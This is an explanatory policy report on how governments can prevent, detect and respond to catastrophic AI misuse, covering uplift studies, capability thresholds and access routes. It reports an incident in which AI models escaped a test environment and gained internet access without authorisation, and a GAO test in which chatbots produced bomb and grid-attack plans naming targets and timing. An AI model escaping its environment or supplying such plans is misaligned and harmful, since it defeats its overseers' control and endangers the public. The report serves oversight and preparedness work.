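# Government planning to prevent and respond to catastrophic AI misuse

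## What a government plan against catastrophic AI misuse has to do

Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause mass casualties or comparable damage to society. Planners worry chiefly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks in which a general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, supplies skill that the attacker lacks. Governments have long had plans for terrorism, epidemics and large cyberattacks. AI changes the early stages of an attack, when the attacker may be relying on a private company's product for part of the work and the company's staff may be the first people able to notice. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and the US government is trying to catch up.

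### What counts as misuse

Intent separates misuse from other ways AI can cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. It defines loss of control separately, as a situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. Two CNAS analysts recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models acting on their own escaped an isolated test environment and gained internet access without authorisation. A plan against misuse would not start from such a case, because there is no hostile person to find.

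The distinction matters because misuse involves someone the authorities can watch, cut off and arrest. But it isn't always clear. An attacker could direct an autonomous program at a target and then lose control of it, and in the first hours of a large outage, responders may not know whether it was deliberate.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), covers both misuse by people and harm that models cause on their own. The California State Assembly's summary of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*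 explains that it also includes a crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. California's thresholds are a useful minimum, but a national planner would probably set higher ones, since ordinary emergency services already deal with incidents of fifty casualties.

### The basic terms

Uplift is how much more likely or more damaging an attack becomes because the attacker has AI. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a trained scientist's from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. The novice's chance grows tenfold while the scientist's only doubles, but the scientist's rises by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the novice. AI therefore adds as much risk through one malicious scientist as through about 56 malicious novices. Which group should worry a government more depends on how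 many malicious people each contains, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which group AI helps most.

Researchers measure uplift by giving one group an AI model and another only the internet, and comparing how well both do a task. Laws and treaties bar them from real weapons work, so they usually substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty. Early studies found little or no uplift, but a later one, which used models without safeguards, found substantial uplift. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. A model can give an attacker substantial uplift but add little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already available.

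Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. How well they work depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers, where the provider can monitor use and cut off access. With restricted access, the provider also limits the model, or its sensitive functions, to vetted users. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers. Users can then remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model.

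A warning indicator is an observable sign that a dangerous capability, access to it or an attack is getting closer. A trigger is a level of that indicator that sets off an action agreed in advance. In a hypothetical example, the indicator might be the number of accounts a company bans each month for seeking help with weapons. The trigger might be a doubling of that number, which would require the company to telephone a named official the same day. AI companies already publish if-then commitments of this kind. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's threshold sets off only the developer's own measures. The government has to decide what it will do when that threshold is reached.

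### Prevention, warning and response

A plan has to cover prevention, warning and response. Prevention means keeping dangerous AI help, and the materials an attack needs, from people who would use them to cause harm. Warning means noticing that prevention is failing and telling someone who can act. Response covers stopping an attack under way, treating the victims, restoring damaged systems and finding the attacker.

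Other schemes divide the work differently. The US National Preparedness Goal has five mission areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery), none of which is warning. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, including monitoring and early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. There is a good case for treating warning as a separate job for AI misuse, because private firms hold so much of the early evidence but have no power to act on it outside their own products.

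That is also why no single body can do all three. An AI company can see what people ask its model, but it cannot search a house and rarely knows who its customers associate with. Intelligence agencies may know a hostile group well without knowing what its members type into a chatbot. Health, police and cyber agencies hold the powers needed once an attack begins, but they are often the last to hear about it. CNAS adds that companies lack the national-security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks on the country's behalf.

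Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against a library of crisis scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. They judged that existing institutions could supply several of the capabilities at short notice for biological and cyber attacks, but that this was much less true for loss of control. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and treats the ranking as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, because countries already have hospitals, epidemiologists and cyber-response teams, but their connections to AI companies are weak.

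### An invented case

Suppose a man with a little laboratory training wants to cause an outbreak. The case is invented and the stages are simplified.

| Stage | Who could see it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| He asks a hosted model for help with a pathogen | The AI company | The company, by refusing, banning the account and reporting him |
| He switches to an open-weight model on his own computer | Nobody, unless police or an intelligence agency already watch him | Police, if they have legal grounds; the model's developer can do nothing |
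| He orders custom DNA | The supplier, if it screens orders | The supplier, by questioning or refusing the order; police, if the supplier tells them |
| He starts work in a laboratory | Colleagues, or whoever runs the premises | The laboratory, by shutting him out; police, by searching and arresting |
| People fall ill | Doctors, hospital laboratories and disease-surveillance teams | Health agencies, by treating and containing; police, by tracing the source, perhaps with the AI company's records |

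The second row is the biggest problem for the plan. Bengio and colleagues observe that capable open-weight models let cyberattackers move their AI use offline, beyond any oversight, and the would-be poisoner can do the same. The company may not see him again after the first row, so if it bans his account and tells nobody, the warning is lost.

Someone using AI to plan a biological attack may be detected when he tries to buy physical material. In synthesis screening, makers of custom DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the White House's July 2025 AI strategy calls for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. Because this applies only to buyers with federal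 money, it catches a person using his own money only if suppliers run the same checks on everybody.

A ban or a refused order is weak evidence on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI companies ban 10,000 people a year over biological questions, that DNA suppliers turn away 2,000 customers, and that one dangerous man is in both groups. Nearly all the others are students, researchers or cranks. No police force can investigate 12,000 people, but if only four names appear on both lists, it can investigate those four. Neither the companies nor the suppliers can compare the lists alone. The comparison also requires pooling records about thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, which is a real drawback, and it fails if the man gave a false name to just one of the two.

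### The two American plans of 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had left an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials in many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team was responsible for dealing with them. Late that year, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, took up the issue. The department commissioned a report in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, and the brothers' company, Gladstone AI, delivered it in February 2024, at 247 pages.

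*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies and AI laboratories. It sets out five lines of effort: interim safeguards, preparedness, safety research, a regulatory agency with a liability regime, and international law. The preparedness part, which reads like an outline of the work planners now face, calls for interagency working groups, training for officials, a framework of indications and warnings, and contingency plans based on scenarios.

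Hardly anyone discussed that part. Press coverage focused on the proposal that Congress outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and on the suggestion that publishing the weights of powerful models might become a crime. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training limit, and asked whether a ban on open release would send developers to Europe. On open release, Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that someone may adapt a seemingly safe model into a weapon after its release, and then "you just take the damage". Harris is right that release is irreversible, but Allen's objection also stands, since American law cannot bind a foreign developer. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government.

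The second plan came a few months later and had no official sponsor. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrowed scenario analysis from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. For each scenario they described a threat and a plausible course of events, then asked how the federal government would detect it and what it could do. They developed three scenarios in full. In the first, an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, which is directly about misuse, a company's own tests show that a model has dangerous biological capabilities. Engineers add safeguards, and executives publish the weights even though some of the scientists object that the safeguards may not last. Within months someone finds a cheap way round the safeguards.

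Wasil and colleagues sorted the gaps they found under detection, escalation and response.

- On detection, the reporting rules of the time, which came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, covered the results of formal safety tests. If a developer noticed an alarming capability some other way, halfway through building a model, it had no duty to tell anyone.
- On escalation, a junior official who received a worrying report might not know where to send it, and a senior one might not see why it was worrying.
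- On response, officials had barely begun to consider many of the scenarios, and their options would shrink sharply once a model's weights were out.

Their ten recommendations follow from this. Government staff should regularly interview employees at the leading AI companies, and auditors should work inside those companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. At least one existing tip line, such as those run by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or its cyber agency CISA, should have staff who can recognise a report of an AI emergency. A new preparedness office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write the response plans and alert the president. The plans should include triggers, simple flowcharts and the phone numbers of the people to call, and officials should rehearse them. The other recommendations cover expertise, protection of model weights, clearer division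 of duties among agencies, and coordination with other countries.

The study rests on the reasoning of four people, who did not run a drill or test whether any tip line would have coped. The gaps it identifies are therefore informed guesses, though plausible ones. It also argues that preparedness does not get in the way of innovation, which is true of drills and telephone lists but much less true of resident auditors or limits on open release. Its biggest omission is in the biological scenario, which covers detection and prevention but not response. The study concludes that nobody can take back published weights, so it recommends concentrating on prevention and says nothing about hospitals, DNA suppliers or police. A government that followed it would still not know what to do once people fell ill.

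### Changes up to December 2026

The danger has become less hypothetical. In 2025 several major developers released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The federal reporting rules that Wasil and colleagues had hoped to strengthen lapsed when the government revoked the 2023 executive order. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included parts of the preparedness agenda, but CNAS judged it a high-level blueprint that left questions of authority and implementation open. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

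At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October. In early December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies, which are 31 December for hiring outside auditors and January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors fall short of the resident inspectors in the 2024 study, because the companies choose and pay them and the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

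Binding duties have come from the states. SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting duties like these are only as useful as the government's ability to check a report, find out who is behind the threat and contain it. Their first proposed remedy, which costs almost nothing, is to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis before it happens. The lead agency is answerable for the task, and other agencies support it.

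## Deciding which AI capabilities need a joint plan

A government must decide which kinds of crisis to plan for before it can name a lead agency for each. The list has to be short because several agencies and companies must agree on each joint plan and rehearse it together, which takes up senior people's time for years, and most harmful uses of AI don't warrant that.

### Selection criteria

For planning purposes, a capability is something an AI model enables a particular kind of person to do. Six questions help decide whether a capability needs a joint plan.

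- How much harm could one successful attack do? A contagious disease could kill people on several continents, while a poison released in one building could not.
- How much uplift does AI give over a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert?
- How many people could use it? Far more people own a laptop than have access to a laboratory.
- How fast would the harm spread? Some diseases and some malicious programs reach new victims without further effort by the attacker.
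- How long would defences take to catch up? A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a small hospital may take months to install the fix, and a new vaccine usually takes longer still.
- Could one agency or company deal with the problem alone?

The last question rules out many candidates. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how AI produces high-quality phishing messages and fake video. Millions of people could use AI this way, and the uplift is real. But banks, email providers and police forces already deal with fraud, mostly within their own remits, so they need more staff and better tools before they need a joint plan.

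The answers also depend on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into a working capability. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes a model's safeguards less useful. States gain least in relative terms, although a small improvement to a large programme may matter more than a big one to an amateur's. A planner should therefore list "helping a novice make a known biological agent" and "helping an expert design a new one" as separate entries, because different agencies would spot them.

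### What models know about biology

The best-known measure of practical biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems that arise in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, left out openly hazardous material and focused on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. A person or model must pick every correct statement from a list to score on a question, so even specialists get low marks. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%.

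GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 52.0% on the virology test when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, beating every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. Planners therefore no longer learn much about new models by comparing them with experts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had come close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, but not on the virology test.

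A high score doesn't show whether people do better with the model than without it. In an early uplift study, OpenAI gave 100 participants either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone, and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement in planning a biological threat. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared attack plans from 15 small teams and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model, but the models it tested dated from the summer of 2023.

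Results with 2025 models look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so people were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

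The study was small, participants knew which group they were in, and some had experience testing AI models. These limitations make the exact figure uncertain, but they are very unlikely to fully explain a fourfold difference. AI helps novices a great deal with problems they can solve at a desk.

### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The team recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The team randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off.

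Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Staff trained them in safety but not in laboratory technique, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The three core tasks in the sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

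So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Models from mid-2025 may therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success, but a fivefold gain is unlikely.

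The trial also left out two obstacles that a real attacker would face, which are obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

### The dispute over test scores

Hong and colleagues conclude that knowledge tests may overstate how much practical help a model gives. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. Some techniques are also easier to show than to describe, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

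*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found a less reassuring explanation. One part of the DNA task required no manual skill, only comparing sequences on a computer and choosing the pieces that fitted together. The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials with a correct choice, because their requests included the right pieces. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method.

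Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. Some failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill were therefore due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. However, the 41% is an upper limit, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

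The argument depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. They argue that only diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years, and that the simplest path to misuse doesn't require this skill.

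The trial supports them in part. More than half of the internet-only group kept human cells healthy through three rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason. But only about one in seventeen participants completed the core sequence, even with all the materials supplied. Basic skills are easier to learn than many people assumed, but combining them is still difficult.

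Specialists' intuitions are a poor substitute for trials like this. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, expected 8% and 16%, which was still too high but much closer to the actual result.

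Test scores seem to be a good measure of how well a model can advise, but they poorly predict what a beginner will achieve with the advice. They are probably better at predicting what trained scientists will achieve, because scientists already have the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts to begin now, and for new trials ideally every six months. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

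Automation may eventually make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which instructions written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequence.

### The newest models in biology

The models in the 2025 trial are now well out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model released on 17 November 2026, including a version with all its biological safeguards removed. The model was highly capable but showed no distinct jump over earlier models, with some scores higher and others lower. Developers are also moving on to tests that more closely resemble research. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support, and another in which it runs a simulated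 laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

The AI company Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos 5 model fell below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a group about which trials of novices provide little evidence.

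The developer Reflection tried to measure marginal risk directly. In a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, and Reflection compared the help they got from an early version of its Beam model with the help from an existing model, Kimi K3. This is the right comparison for a release decision, but the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage. For now, planners have to extrapolate from 2025 laboratory results and 2026 test scores.

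### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Chan and colleagues recount a well-known warning from chemistry, in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity and it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning one of those molecules into a weapon would take much more work, since someone would still have to make, store and release the chemical. Chemical agents also don't spread from person to person, which limits the scale of an attack.

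The only large study to compare all four kinds of weapon is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Amazon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler had $75,000 and tried to acquire and move nuclear material.

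Some participants planned with the internet alone, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The team called uplift material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

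Only the radiological plans met that standard. Raters gave AI-assisted radiological plans about a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 2.6% for biological ones, taking the lower of two expert panels' averages. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer produced plans that met the standard. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so these percentages are experts' guesses. The result is still a reason for governments to plan for more than biological misuse. The study found no meaningful uplift for nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, which governments already guard.

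### Cyberattack

Cyber capability is easier to measure than biological capability, because testers can let a model attack a real program on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, which it had never given a model before. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system's core, and wrote working code to exploit them.

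Anthropic's Mythos models, whose release the company restricts, show the same trend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but only modestly higher than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says the later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests Anthropic reported, which include finding flaws in widely used open-source software and in the Firefox browser.

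After finding a flaw in an organisation's systems, an intruder still has to get in, move between machines, gain higher privileges and reach something valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, therefore also tests whether models can link many such steps together in simulated networks. If a simulation has no defenders watching for intruders, a model's success there is better evidence of what it could do to a neglected network than to a well-guarded one.

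Real attacks have so far been less dramatic than the test results. GAO, relying on industry reporting, describes a case from February 2026 in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker got into devices with stolen passwords, and multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, would have made that much harder. In a second case, from June 2026, skilled attackers sped up their work by building a testing laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new techniques in published research and tried malicious code against different security products.

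GAO reports no mass casualties in either case. Cyberattacks rank below biological misuse on scale of harm, unless the target is something like a power grid or a hospital network. They score higher on the other criteria. Many people can attempt them, they can spread in minutes, and small organisations are slow to repair known flaws. They also need a joint response, because the flaw may be in one company's software, the victims in another sector and the attacker abroad.

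### How companies and the US government set thresholds

A threshold turns evidence of this kind into a decision. The leading companies and the US government each draw the line differently.

| Scheme | Subjects relevant to misuse | How the line works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyber | Two levels, High and Critical |
| Anthropic | Chemistry and biology | CB-1 covers known weapons; CB-2 covers novel weapons and expert-level help |
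| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber | "Critical capability levels" for each subject |
| US government | Cyber only | A classified benchmark and a classified threshold |

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rated models High if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if they could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry.

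Anthropic's levels depend on whom a model could help. An outside review by MCNAIR explains that CB-1 models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Anthropic already treats several of its models as CB-1. The reviewers urge the company to develop new CB-2 tests and arrange independent risk assessments. As far as they know, it last introduced a new automated test for that level in May 2026.

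The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels as points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. Its level for biological and similar weapons covers models that could help attackers with low to medium resources.

A planner can't treat these ratings as equivalent. Gupta and colleagues found that companies' frameworks share the idea of thresholds but differ substantially in how they define and test them. Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of its report on Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall assessments of risk. This is a fair response to ambiguous evidence, but an official cannot act on a long risk report as quickly as on a crossed threshold. A government needs its own table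 showing which rating at each company corresponds to which entry on its list.

Planners also have to decide whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so Fable 5 performs much like the older model in cyber tests. Ordinary users get the filtered version, but anyone who stole the model or got past the filters would have its full capability. A joint plan should therefore start from test results without the filters and treat the safeguards as a separate defence that may fail.

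The US government's threshold comes from the executive order of June 2026. The law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The same agencies set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Developers take part voluntarily and may share new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

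Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But it also leaves hospitals and state governments unable to tell how dangerous a covered model is. GAO says there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in cyber offence or defence, so outsiders have no agreed public standard to use instead.

### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

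A general-purpose model that is very good at cyberattack is often strong in biology too, as both GPT-6.2 models are. The cyber threshold may therefore catch many of the models that worry biologists, but the designation would bring in the wrong people to deal with biological risks. It is meant to give trusted partners early access to strengthen their cyber defences, and no health agency helps to set the threshold. A developer could also stay below the threshold by removing a model's cyber skills while leaving its biological skills intact.

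A test of cyber skills would miss specialised biological models, which are trained on proteins or genetic sequences and mostly have no such skills to measure. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 61.5% of those they rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further on such viruses.

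The obvious remedy is to add a biological threshold alongside the cyber one, set with the health and agriculture departments. It would be harder to run, because a cyber test can produce results within days, while the Active Site trial needed eight weeks of laboratory work, longer than the 30-day window for early access. Officials would have to judge each new model by question tests and simulated tasks, and use occasional laboratory trials to check how well those scores predict laboratory results.

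### An illustrative ranking

A planner can make a first ranking of AI capabilities by multiplying three numbers: attempts per year, how much AI raises the chance of success, and deaths per successful attack. In one invented example, two groups a year attempt a biological attack, AI raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected extra deaths are 2 × 0.004 × 1,000,000, or 8,000 a year. In another invented example, there are fifty attempts at a conventional attack a year, AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%, and a successful attack kills 20 people. The expected extra deaths are 50 × 0.05 × 20, or 50 a year.

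Expected deaths are an average over many years. In the biological case, almost every year would pass without a successful attack. AI would raise the rate from about one successful attack in 500 years to about one in 100.

The biological case starts with a 160-fold lead, but each input is a guess.

| Assumption | Calculation | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack as above | 2 × 0.004 × 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
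| AI only doubles the chance of success | 2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| AI multiplies the chance by 1.42 | 2 × 0.00042 × 1,000,000 | 840 |
| A success kills 10,000 people | 2 × 0.004 × 10,000 | 80 |
| One attempt in ten years, a 1.42-fold rise and 10,000 deaths | 0.1 × 0.00042 × 10,000 | 0.42 |
| Conventional attack as above | 50 × 0.05 × 20 | 50 |

The third row uses the central estimate from Hong and colleagues for a typical laboratory task. At the low end of their range, AI would hinder attackers and prevent 520 expected deaths a year, while at the high end it would add 3,240. The fivefold rise in the original example is well above what the study measured for novices in 2025, though newer models or better-trained attackers might reach it. Applying a result about single tasks to a whole attack also requires a large assumption. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a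 trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The same forecasters' baseline estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range is wider than the gap between the biological and conventional cases, so a ranking based on one forecaster's numbers could easily be reversed using another's.

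The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. If easier planning raised biological attempts from two a year to ten, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 without AI to 50,000 with it, an increase of 48,000. An intelligence agency is better placed than an AI company to estimate the number of attempts, and epidemiologists can estimate deaths better than either.

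Deaths are a poor measure of most cyberattacks. Suppose there are twenty attempts a year on electricity or hospital networks, AI raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each successful attack causes $10 billion of damage. The expected extra damage is $4 billion a year. If the planner counts $10 million of damage as equivalent to one death, that equals 400 deaths, which ranks cyberattack above the conventional case and below most of the biological ones. Halving or doubling the exchange rate would change that ranking considerably.

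A planner can also check how wrong an input would have to be to change the order. With the other figures fixed, the biological case stays ahead until a successful attack kills fewer than 6,250 people or attempts happen less than once every 80 years. It would take several errors in the same direction to push it far down the list. That is a good reason to make a joint plan for biology now, with separate entries for novices and experts, and another for cyberattacks on essential services. Radiological weapons are worth reassessing with each new generation of models, because one model has already crossed a preset threshold before its developer corrected the model. For chemical and nuclear weapons, governments can add AI to the plans they already have.

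## Tracing how attackers could get access to capable models

A joint plan for biological attacks or cyberattacks has to account for every way an attacker could get a capable model. The defender's options after that depend heavily on how the attacker got access. A company can close a chat account in seconds, but nobody can take back a model file that thousands of people have downloaded. Attackers who find one way blocked will try another, so strong safeguards on one product achieve little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without them.

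### Ordinary hosted accounts

Most people reach a frontier model by signing up for a chatbot or by buying access for their own software. Almost anyone can do this, so it is the most likely route for a lone novice. It is also the route that defenders can monitor most closely. The provider can keep records of conversations for the police. It can even withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on the US government's orders, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

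GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes a test of how reliably AI platforms refuse dangerous requests. In spring 2026, investigators tested the four most used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) without telling the companies. Experts helped them choose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned the platforms to the scenarios and identified each platform only by a letter in the published results, so readers cannot tell which product gave which plan.

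| Platform | Kind of attack | Target suggested | Timing suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | A season of the year |

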